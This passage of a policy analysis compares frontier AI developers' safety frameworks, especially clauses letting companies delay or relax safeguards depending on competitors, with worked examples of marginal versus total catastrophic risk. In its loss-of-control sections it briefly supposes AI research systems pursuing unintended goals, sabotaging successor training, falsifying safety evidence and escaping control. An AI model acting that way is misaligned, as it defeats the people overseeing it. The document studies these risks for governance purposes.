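| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence about competitors' progress | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
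| All competitors that have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about all of them | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about the measure | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay |

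Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of everyone else. If it needs four months to build a strong argument for safety, it has to wait four months. If it needs ten, it may resume after six, or somewhat earlier, with the argument unfinished. In effect, Anthropic promises to use its lead to work on safety, but not to make its models safe before it proceeds.

The standard of evidence also favors proceeding. Anthropic is required to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it can end the delay once it stops believing that its lead is significant. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant".

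When all competitors are careful, Anthropic can't use the collective-action argument, because it could slow down to match them without letting a reckless developer take the lead. This promise is therefore the easiest to reconcile with Anthropic's reasoning. It is also hard to trigger, since Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor near the threshold.

The promise to match better and affordable measures is the only one that a single careful competitor can trigger. Unlike the promises to delay, it doesn't depend on highly capable models, so it can apply well before the research automation threshold. Williams and Freund welcomed it as support for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's best practices.

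### When Anthropic has no commitment to delay

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to have highly capable models, and one competitor has excellent safeguards while the other has almost none. Anthropic may go ahead without a strong argument for safety, because it has no clear lead, and without first matching the better safeguards, because not all its competitors are careful. Meanwhile, it must make a significant effort to adopt any of the more careful competitor's measures that are clearly better and practical.

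One careless developer near the threshold is enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay, and adding five more careful competitors would not change that.

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay require clear or strong evidence, so the wording also doesn't oblige it to wait if it can't tell how close a competitor is, or how careful. Companies do much of their most advanced work in private, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its best judgment.

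The definition of a highly capable model adds to the difficulty. One way a model can meet it is by being able to replace Anthropic's research staff. To decide whether a competitor is about to have such a model, Anthropic would have to estimate how well an unreleased system it has never used could do the work of Anthropic's researchers.

Part of this gap follows from the collective-action argument, because Anthropic thinks that stopping alone could make the world less safe in a close race with at least one reckless developer. But the gap is wider than the argument justifies, since it also includes races in which every developer is careful but some can't prove it, and races in which Anthropic leads but isn't sure of it. A delay in those races might do little harm, but Anthropic hasn't promised one.

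### Decisions that rest on marginal risk

Anthropic can proceed in the gap, but it must explain its decision in its regular risk reports. For each kind of danger, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, which is the risk its systems pose regardless of what others do. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the combined danger from everyone's AI. This keeps one of the duties from the old footnote, but the duty no longer applies only when Anthropic lowers its safeguards.

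Additional rules apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is relatively small. It must then add four things to the report:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
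- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including benefits to safety research and policy;
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

The last item replaces the footnote's requirement that Anthropic invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic now only has to report what it did, which could be very little, although reporting so little would be embarrassing.

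Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, which lets the chief executive's decision stand unless the board overrules it.

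The procedure has weak points. Anthropic must make the disclosures when its reasoning rests "partly" on marginal risk, but needs the approvals only when marginal risk plays a major role, and Anthropic decides which description fits. If it judges that the risk across the industry is only moderate, it doesn't have to make the four disclosures.

The approval rule also has a timing problem because it covers only the regular risk reports. Anthropic could start using a new model internally between reports and review that decision in the next one. A significantly riskier model would require a separate analysis sooner, but the policy doesn't require the board or the trust to approve that analysis. If AI research had sped up greatly, the model might already have helped to build its successor by the time the board and the trust considered the argument for using it.

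### Changes up to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the February wording of the three promises in Appendix A, the four disclosures and the rule on approval. None of the recent policy changes listed on the contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concerns competitors.

However, since version 3.1 (April 2), Anthropic has stated in the introduction to Appendix A that the promises don't prevent it from being cautious in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the promises don't cover. This addresses the gap but doesn't close it, because a company can strongly consider a pause and decide against it. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

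Anthropic has since held models back voluntarily, so the lack of a commitment to delay doesn't mean that it won't delay. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but also that Anthropic had taken voluntary steps on its own to slow down. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that one of these steps was to pause the general release of new advanced models.

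The scope of the promises has also changed, though their wording has not, because they depend on the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) measured doubled progress against only one baseline, the rate expected without significant help from AI. In July, Anthropic added a second baseline, the fastest rate it had observed, and began to require that even greater acceleration "seems likely", where previously it was enough that this could happen. Both changes make this route to meeting the definition harder, so the promises to delay may take effect later than under the April version.

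Since version 3.2 (April 29), the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These changes could make the trust's approval of a marginal-risk argument more meaningful, because it can now get an independent opinion first.

### Williams and Freund's overall judgment

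Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They thought this made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators, whereas a report that admits to an unacceptable risk but defends going ahead would draw less. They became more positive after studying the new version more closely. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the footnote had made the promise conditional.

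Their main argument compares three options Anthropic had. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the footnote to get around it, which would give it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards and was the only frontier company to explain its decisions about internal models in a structured way.

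This is a good argument for honesty, but dropping the promise doesn't remove the bad incentive they identify. Anthropic can still justify a decision by arguing that its marginal risk is small, so it still benefits from reaching that conclusion. The disclosures and approvals make a weak argument harder for Anthropic to rely on.

Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. Under the old policy, such a declaration could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. But the new version gives Anthropic a reason to conclude that its competitors are close behind or careless, since either conclusion can release it from a promise to delay.

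Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. They objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and so is largely "grading its own homework". They concluded that the effect of version 3.0 would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

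### The contrast with OpenAI

Under section 4.3 of its framework, OpenAI must meet a requirement unless it satisfies the clause's conditions, which include a public acknowledgement. If it can't confirm a rival's conduct, the requirement still applies.

Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence that it leads or that all its competitors near the threshold are careful. Otherwise it may proceed without invoking any provision, so there may be no announcement. Outsiders might learn its reasoning from the next risk report, up to six months later.

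If neither company could find out what a secretive rival was doing, OpenAI would therefore have to keep its required safeguards, at least under section 4.3, while Anthropic could continue without the safeguards it recommends for the industry.

Anthropic has the stricter procedure if it relies heavily on marginal risk, because both its board and the trust must agree. But it could also justify a decision by arguing that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, without comparing itself with competitors. In that case, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the report themselves.

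## Other developers' clauses and ways to proceed without using one

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most explicit provisions about competitors. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta take other companies into account less explicitly, mostly through the baselines they use to judge a model's risk or security. xAI's current framework has no such language.

### Google DeepMind

In version 3.1 of its framework, published on April 17, 2026, Google DeepMind writes that some protections would reduce risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This condition matters most for automated research. The company recommends RAND's security level 4 for a model that can automate a research team's work, but adds that the whole frontier AI field must adopt it, presumably because a thief could otherwise steal an equally capable model from whichever company protected it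 least.

Google DeepMind's rule for accepting risk would let it wait for others before adopting level 4, though it doesn't state that it will. It can meet the recommended level or judge its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching or exceeding the security of similar models elsewhere. If every other company protected such models at level 2, Google DeepMind could in principle decide that level 2 was enough. It aims to inform governments when a model past a threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but it would probably not think this applied if it had just judged its security adequate.

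When Google DeepMind assesses the risk that people will misuse a model it may release, it can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if those models are just as capable and have few protections, releasing one more probably adds little risk. Its framework lists this factor for misuse but not for automated research. The lists give examples rather than complete criteria, but the framework's definition of a safety case draws the same distinction, so the omission is probably deliberate. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between misuse and automated research.

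### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, is separate from OpenAI's legal compliance document of the same name. Microsoft's framework has no clause about rivals' conduct. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can, with no exception for competition.

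Other companies' models can still affect whether Microsoft reaches that point. When Microsoft rates a model's risk, it considers the "marginal capability uplift" over tools that are already available, including open-weights models, which anyone can download. This can influence whether the model is rated low, medium, high or critical, and only the top two ratings require further mitigations. A rival's release could therefore lower the rating of a Microsoft model. OpenAI fixes some of its points of comparison at a past date to prevent this. It is less clear whether a rival's release could affect Microsoft's rating for automated research. The critical level there is a model that can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" at a fraction of the cost of human labor, and whether a model can do that doesn't depend on what else is available.

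Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, doesn't permit the company to relax its safeguards because of a rival. Its baselines are inconsistent, though. Meta tracks only catastrophes that people couldn't already cause without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release of a dangerous chatbot wouldn't take any catastrophe off Meta's list. But in its uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, the comparison group may use existing AI models. Suppose novices complete 20% of a laboratory task with textbooks, 60% with a rival's model and 65% with Meta's. If the comparison group used the rival's model, the measured uplift from Meta's would be 5 percentage points rather than 45.

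That problem doesn't extend to Meta's test for automated research, which a model meets if it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or has substantially accelerated AI progress. Competition could instead affect how Meta applies its security rule. At the critical level, Meta promises to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and a company that feared falling behind might well call an expensive control impracticable.

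xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June 30, neither ties safeguards to what rivals do nor measures risk against their models. It also has no threshold for automated research, so there is no specific requirement that a clause could relax. The previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, allowed models to answer some otherwise restricted questions if the information was already easy to find, for example through an internet search.

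The thresholds in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* cover automated research, and Amazon won't deploy a model that exceeds one of them without appropriate mitigations. The company says it will update the framework as models and the science of testing them advance.

### Five kinds of provision

The provisions that depend explicitly on other developers fall into five kinds:

- **Permission to relax if a rival is careless.** OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer has a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection.
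- **Adoption only if others adopt.** Anthropic recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone. Google DeepMind's position on level 4 security comes close to this.
- **A duty to match careful rivals.** Anthropic must match its competitors' overall reduction of risk if all those near the research automation threshold can make a strong argument for safety.
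- **A duty to delay while ahead.** Anthropic must use a clear lead at that threshold to work on safety.
- **A duty to stop competing and help a rival.** In its 2018 Charter, which is a statement of principles rather than a safety framework, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it.

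The Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI frameworks contain none of the three duties. Google DeepMind refers to matching other companies' security as one way to show that its own is adequate, so the test would be easier to pass if other companies' security were weak.

Comparisons with models already on the market, such as the one Microsoft makes, work in practice much like a permission to relax, but without conditions such as OpenAI's duty to stay more protective than the rival. They are not conditional promises and don't fit any of the five kinds.

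### Three ways to proceed without a clause

A company can go ahead with weaker safeguards without a competitor-conduct clause by finding that its model hasn't crossed the threshold, redefining the threshold, or rewriting the framework. The table compares these options with invoking a clause like OpenAI's and meeting its conditions.

| Route | What the public would see | What the developer would escape |
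|---|---|---|
| Invoking the clause | An acknowledgement that the company has lowered its safeguards because of a rival | The original level of safeguards, but none of the clause's conditions |
| Finding that the model has not crossed the threshold | A negative result in a safety report, or possibly nothing if the model stays inside the company | The safeguards due at the threshold and all the clause's conditions |
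| Redefining the threshold | A new version of the framework, perhaps with a line in its change log | The same, for every model that falls below the new threshold |
| Rewriting the framework | A new document, often with an announcement that stresses improvements | Any requirement the company removes, possibly including the clause's own conditions |

A negative finding is often correct. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report from October, says that automated research had produced no significant end-to-end acceleration and that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Both findings are consistent with not having reached thresholds that require substantial acceleration or the full automation of a team's work. But a company overstating its case could publish much the same sentences, because the evidence comes from its own research operations.

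Different measures of the same model can also support different conclusions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discussed an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. On a general index of capabilities, however, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimated to be about a month of progress. He suspected that the index understated the model's capabilities, because Anthropic had built the model for internal work and might not have given it many general skills.

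A company has less to gain from finding that a borderline model is below a threshold if it does some of the safety work either way. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, so it didn't have to write the "affirmative case" about misalignment that its policy then required for models that had. But when it launched the previous model, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

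Redefinition is easier to spot, at least at Anthropic, which publishes marked-up copies of many new versions of its framework. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger it was most concerned about. Mowshowitz found that the new wording covered only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, and worried that it left out other routes to such a weapon.

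Google DeepMind can also move its alert thresholds, which it sets below the real thresholds to give early warning. If a model sets off an alert but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the real threshold is still distant, its response may include updating the alert. That may be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but the framework doesn't require the company to announce the change.

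A developer can weaken its commitments most by rewriting its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0. Meta made a less drastic change. In its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, it promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical level and it could not mitigate the risk. Version 2 replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". The new text still allows development to continue only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, so the practical difference may be small. However, the table of thresholds has a looser requirement, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". Another change made the framework stricter. A model now generally counts as high or critical risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, where previously it had to "uniquely enable" one.

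Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new version and called it "significantly updated and more rigorous". That fairly describes much of the document, which added the risk of losing control of AI and required more public reporting. But readers would have had to compare the versions or read the change log at the end of the 44-page document to learn that the new one had dropped "Stop".

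Some framework changes are harder for the public to notice. xAI's December framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The June version has neither limit and no change log. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, v3.1 was Google DeepMind's only framework update without a press release. Microsoft promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them. If new models arrived every four weeks, which OpenAI gives as an example of a Critical pace, Microsoft could build a whole generation of models under new rules before anyone outside the company knew about them.

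### Will companies change thresholds that their models cross?

Mowshowitz takes safety frameworks seriously but not literally because of how he expects companies to apply their thresholds. In August 2026, he predicted that if a frontier company's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. If a model technically fell short of a threshold but was obviously risky in the way the threshold was meant to capture, he expected the company to act as though the model had crossed it.

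A small episode at Anthropic in 2024 resembles the first prediction, although it concerned a testing schedule rather than a capability threshold. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it judged that the delay had posed minimal risk. The next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic gave the plausible reason that rushed tests are worse at revealing what a model can do, but the change still loosened a limit that the company had missed.

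Developers have good reasons to revise their definitions. They wrote the early thresholds before the abilities existed, and some, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research, turned out to be ambiguous. Microsoft expects better science to add some requirements and make others unnecessary. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because if they never could, they would never write strict ones. He objects to how easily they do it, especially with a release pending, when people are most likely to rationalize. He wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, and to make a real sacrifice in doing so.

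Timing and direction are therefore better guides than the stated reason, since a company can nearly always cite improved knowledge. A revision is more suspect if it loosens a rule and comes when a model is close to crossing it. Anthropic's clarification of its research automation threshold in April 2026 partly fits that description. It ruled out doubled productivity, the reading that would have been easier to meet, seven months before the company announced that it had met the threshold. But the announcement counts against the first prediction, because Anthropic could have kept quiet or changed the definition again instead. OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August supports the converse prediction, since the company slowed down before it had established that the model was Critical.

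A developer could keep the benefits of revision by judging any model already in testing by both the old definition and the new one. The Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI frameworks contain no such rule. Meta writes that after a revision it "may choose to reevaluate certain models", so Meta decides which ones.

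## Marginal risk and why it differs for automated research

OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's old footnote and the comparisons with models already on the market share an argument with four steps:

- What matters is the total risk of catastrophe, whichever company causes it.
- A careless rival has already raised that total.
- The company's own safeguards therefore prevent less harm than they would if the rival were careful.
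- So the company can relax them without adding much to the total.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third depends on how the harm would occur, and it is much weaker for automated research than for weapons.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and baselines

A company's marginal risk, unlike its absolute risk, depends on the baseline used for comparison. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. It is easier to estimate than absolute risk because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. A company can compare its model with human performance, an earlier year's technology or its own previous model. They object mainly to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

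Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers were inconsistent about whether their baselines included existing AI. A baseline that includes existing AI rises with each dangerous release, so every new model can look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new language model with existing ones can be useful, but warns that relying on this baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially.

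In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable is a substantial assumption, because some of the risk from rivals' systems is avoidable if a company's decision to continue or stop affects what its rivals do.

### When one unguarded model is enough

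The argument works best for misuse, because an attacker refused by one model can turn to a rival's unfiltered one, which makes the risk substitutable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download, and concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap, accessible capabilities. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes safety frameworks as especially valuable when a model does more than substitute for similarly effective existing tools.

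Even for misuse, the argument depends on several assumptions, of which Williams and colleagues list three: attackers know about the rival's model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues find the first two questionable and the third unlikely. For instance, an attacker may use the best-known model without realizing that a less famous one has weaker filters.

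Suppose 100 people ask a company's model for help with a weapon and it refuses them all. Eighty then get the help from a rival's carelessly guarded model, and the other 20 give up. If the company removed its filters, its model would help all 100, but only 20 of them would otherwise have gone without help. The added harm would therefore be one-fifth of what it would be if the rival's model also refused. If everyone who was refused knew about the rival's model and could use it, removing the filters would add no harm.

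Accidents are different because bad health advice from one chatbot doesn't make bad advice from another harmless, and the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator agreeing to let an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Part of the danger from automated research is substitutable too, because a thief needs only one capable model and could steal it from any company that has one. The marginal-risk argument is therefore much more persuasive for security controls than for the safeguards that keep a company's own systems under control. Security controls are all that OpenAI specifically requires at its High level of self-improvement.

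### Why losing control is different

If two companies have each handed most of their research to AI systems, the systems at either one might pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotage the training of their successors or falsify the evidence about their safety. Each program can fail by itself, without an attacker choosing between them, so good safeguards at one company prevent a failure there even if the other company's program fails. The risks are additive, meaning that each program adds a further chance of catastrophe.

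OpenAI separates these two routes to harm elsewhere in its framework. It lists safeguards such as refusals and usage monitoring against malicious users, and safeguards such as oversight of the model's actions and restricted permissions against a misaligned model that causes harm autonomously. Section 4.3 applies the same conditions to both routes.

Some of the literature on measuring AI risk makes a similar distinction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for new ones, such as rogue AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that first estimates the risk without language models, largely from historical frequencies, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that this applies somewhat differently to loss of control, which has no such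 baseline. Loss of control can't happen without AI, so a company's contribution can look smaller than its absolute risk only if the baseline includes other companies' AI.

Williams and colleagues think relaxing safeguards is even more likely to raise total risk from loss of control than from misuse. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, they write, two could double the probability. They add that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behavior or exchange code and strategies, which would make the total risk greater than the sum of the models' individual risks.

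In *Marginal risk is BS*, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger makes the same point with the example of a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. In Krueger's view, learning that a second laboratory is equally careless does not make the first one's conduct acceptable. Over a year, one such laboratory would have about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic, and two would have about a 21% chance between them.

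Williams and colleagues mention that people in biosecurity do occasionally reason the other way, judging the added risk from one more laboratory to be fairly low if several already work with a virus. That can make sense for theft, because a thief already has several places to try, but not for leaks, because each laboratory can have its own.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and not estimates for any real company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low.

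Suppose a rival's automated research program has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company's own program has a 2% chance with full safeguards and a 5% chance with relaxed ones. For now, assume that the two programs fail independently and that neither affects the other. The world avoids catastrophe only if both programs avoid it, so:

total risk = 1 − (1 − company's risk) × (1 − rival's risk)

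| What the company does | Its absolute risk | Rival's absolute risk | Total risk | Company's marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Goes ahead with full safeguards | 2% | 10% | 11.8% | 1.8 points |
| Goes ahead with relaxed safeguards | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 4.5 points |

Relaxing the safeguards raises the company's own risk by 3 percentage points and total risk by 2.7. The rival's carelessness cancels only the remaining 0.3 points, a tenth of what the company adds. In general:

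added risk = rise in the company's own risk × (1 − rival's risk)

The rival reduces the company's marginal risk only in cases where the rival would have caused a catastrophe anyway. To halve that marginal risk, it would need a 50% chance of causing one. In the weapons example the equivalent figure was 80%, the share of would-be attackers who got help from the rival's model instead. A rival can easily make a company's filters redundant without being close to certain to lose control of its own research.

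An extra 2.7 percentage points would be very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, since the harm at stake could kill thousands of people. The condition would be easier to meet if the company's own risk rose only slightly, say from 0.002% to 0.005%. But then the increase would be small almost entirely because the company was safe, not because the rival was careless. If the rival's risk were 0.01%, it would cancel one ten-thousandth of the increase.

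How a company presents an increase in risk can affect whether it sounds meaningful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Krueger warns that a company can also make any increase look small by splitting it into smaller steps. If the company in the example relaxed its safeguards in ten equal steps, each would add about 0.27 points. OpenAI doesn't specify in its clause whether it would judge adjustments separately or together.

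Companies' frameworks also don't offer much help in deciding how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify. It also marked Google DeepMind down for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment decisions.

### When the failures are linked

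The assumption of independence favors the critics of marginal risk and is probably too strong. Krueger concedes in a footnote that developers use similar technology, so their failures may be correlated. Two AIs might also both go rogue when either alone would have killed everyone, in which case the second would add no further harm.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that the training methods both companies use have a flaw that makes advanced systems try to escape human control, and that there is no danger otherwise. If the flaw exists, the rival always fails, and the company fails in a fifth of those cases with full safeguards and in half with relaxed ones. The company's own risk is still 2% or 5%, as before, but total risk is 10% either way, because the company never fails unless the rival does too. The marginal-risk argument therefore fully holds in this case, since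 relaxing the company's safeguards adds nothing to total risk.

In a less extreme case, the flaw has a 20% chance of existing. If it exists, the rival has a 50% chance of failing, and the company has a 10% chance of failing with full safeguards or 25% with relaxed ones. Given the flaw, the two failures are independent. The individual risks are the same as in the original example, but total risk now rises from 11% to 12.5%, so relaxing the safeguards adds 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.7.

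The formula still works if the rival's overall risk is replaced with its chance of failing in the situations where relaxed safeguards would make the company fail. That chance could be well above 10%. For example, monitoring matters most when a model is misaligned, and if shared methods caused the misalignment, the rival's model might well be misaligned too. Other failures would be specific to one company, such as setting up a secure test environment incorrectly or ignoring a warning.

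A company that relied on this correlation would have to argue that its systems were likely to fail for the same reasons as its careless rival's. It would also have to argue that the rival was likely to fail in those situations, which is a much stronger claim than saying the rival has worse safeguards.

Even a complete overlap might not settle who is responsible. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all five operators liable. Williams and colleagues see a similar legal risk for AI companies that weaken their safeguards because of a competitor, although they didn't do a full legal analysis.

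### Could going ahead make the rival safer?

The best objection to this calculation is that it wrongly assumes the rival's risk stays the same whatever the company does. A company that keeps going might produce safety research that the rival uses, influence the rival's conduct, or keep a lead that would otherwise pass to someone less careful. The world could lose these benefits if the company halted.

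In the example, total risk is 10% if the company halts. If it goes ahead with relaxed safeguards, total risk stays at 10% only if the rival's risk falls to about 5.3%, since 1 − 0.95 × 0.947 is roughly 0.10. The company's participation would have to reduce the rival's risk by about 4.7 points, or nearly half.

Going ahead with full safeguards is much easier to justify, because the rival's risk would have to fall by only 1.8 points, to 8.2%. Relaxing the safeguards therefore has to reduce that risk by about another 2.9 points. If the company could share the same research and have the same influence while keeping its safeguards, those benefits would support going ahead but not relaxing the safeguards, so the case for relaxing them has to rest on the benefits of the extra speed.

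The break-even would be easier to reach with several rivals, because published research can help all of them. With three rivals at 10% each, total risk under a halt would be 27.1%. Going ahead with relaxed safeguards would result in the same total risk if each rival's risk fell by about 1.6 percentage points. Linked failures also make the break-even easier to reach, since research that found and fixed a flaw in shared methods would protect every company that used them.

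Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies could reduce catastrophic risks by testing safety jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but warns that they may avoid even beneficial cooperation for fear of antitrust scrutiny.

A developer's influence on its rivals may be too slow. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. If a new generation of models arrived every four weeks, there would be about 18 generations in that time. OpenAI's clause also applies only when a rival lacks comparable safeguards, so any influence OpenAI had would not yet have worked on that rival.

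Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, makes a stronger case for influence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the change. Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, and that a company that paused alone in the political climate of early 2026 would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and energize other developers, probably helping them raise money and recruit. Karnofsky was arguing against a commitment to pause and did not claim that a pause could never be right.

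If Karnofsky is right about the reaction, a halt might raise the rival's risk from 10% to 12%. Going ahead with relaxed safeguards would then carry the same total risk as halting if it brought the rival's risk down to 7.4%. But Williams and Freund think a pause could be a credible signal that prompts others to act. If a pause reduced the rival's risk to 8%, going ahead would have to bring that risk down to 3.2% to match it. The comparison therefore depends as much on how rivals would react to a halt as on the benefits of continuing.

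A lead could matter even if the rival never became any safer. A commenter on Krueger's post imagines three developers, each 80% likely to build a superintelligence capable of killing everyone and only 10% likely to have aligned it well enough by then. In this scenario, the first such system decides the outcome, because a well-aligned one would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds 2.9 percentage points.

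In the two-company example, the same assumption makes going ahead safer than halting, even if the rival becomes no safer. Suppose one of the companies is certain to build a decisive system, and each is equally likely to be first. Total risk is then the average of the two companies' risks, which is 7.5% if the company has relaxed its safeguards. If it halts, the rival is certain to be first and the risk is 10%.

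That still doesn't automatically justify relaxing the safeguards. With full safeguards and the same chance of being first, total risk would be 6%. Relaxing them would be worthwhile only if full safeguards slowed the company so much that its chance of being first fell below about 31%. This reasoning also depends on the first system being able and allowed to stop later ones. Otherwise, the rival could still cause a catastrophe after losing the race, and the risks would add up as before.

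### Ways that going ahead could raise the rival's risk

A more advanced model is also a more attractive target for thieves. Karnofsky writes that if the best-resourced states made stealing model weights a top priority, the measures needed to make theft difficult would be extreme, and seem incompatible in the near term with developing AI at high speed. A company that relaxed its safeguards to move faster could therefore lose its model to the competitors it hoped to stay ahead of. If a thief used the stolen model to run a third research program with an independent 5% risk, total risk in the example would rise from 14.5% to 18.8%.

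Rivals can learn from a company's methods without stealing anything. If the company demonstrates a much faster way to automate research, rivals might copy the technique but not the safeguards. They might also hurry because the company is still competing. Krueger notes that more developers intensify competition, which may encourage more risk-taking.

Suppose copying and haste raised the rival's risk from 10% to 12%. Total risk with relaxed safeguards would then be 16.4%. The company's safety research and influence would have to cut the rival's risk by about 6.7 percentage points, rather than 4.7, to bring total risk down to what it would be if the company halted.

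## What follows when several developers hold such clauses

A clause about competitors works differently when the competitors have such clauses too. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, all have models past the research automation threshold. On an invented ten-point scale, A's safeguards score 9, B's score 7 and C's score 3.

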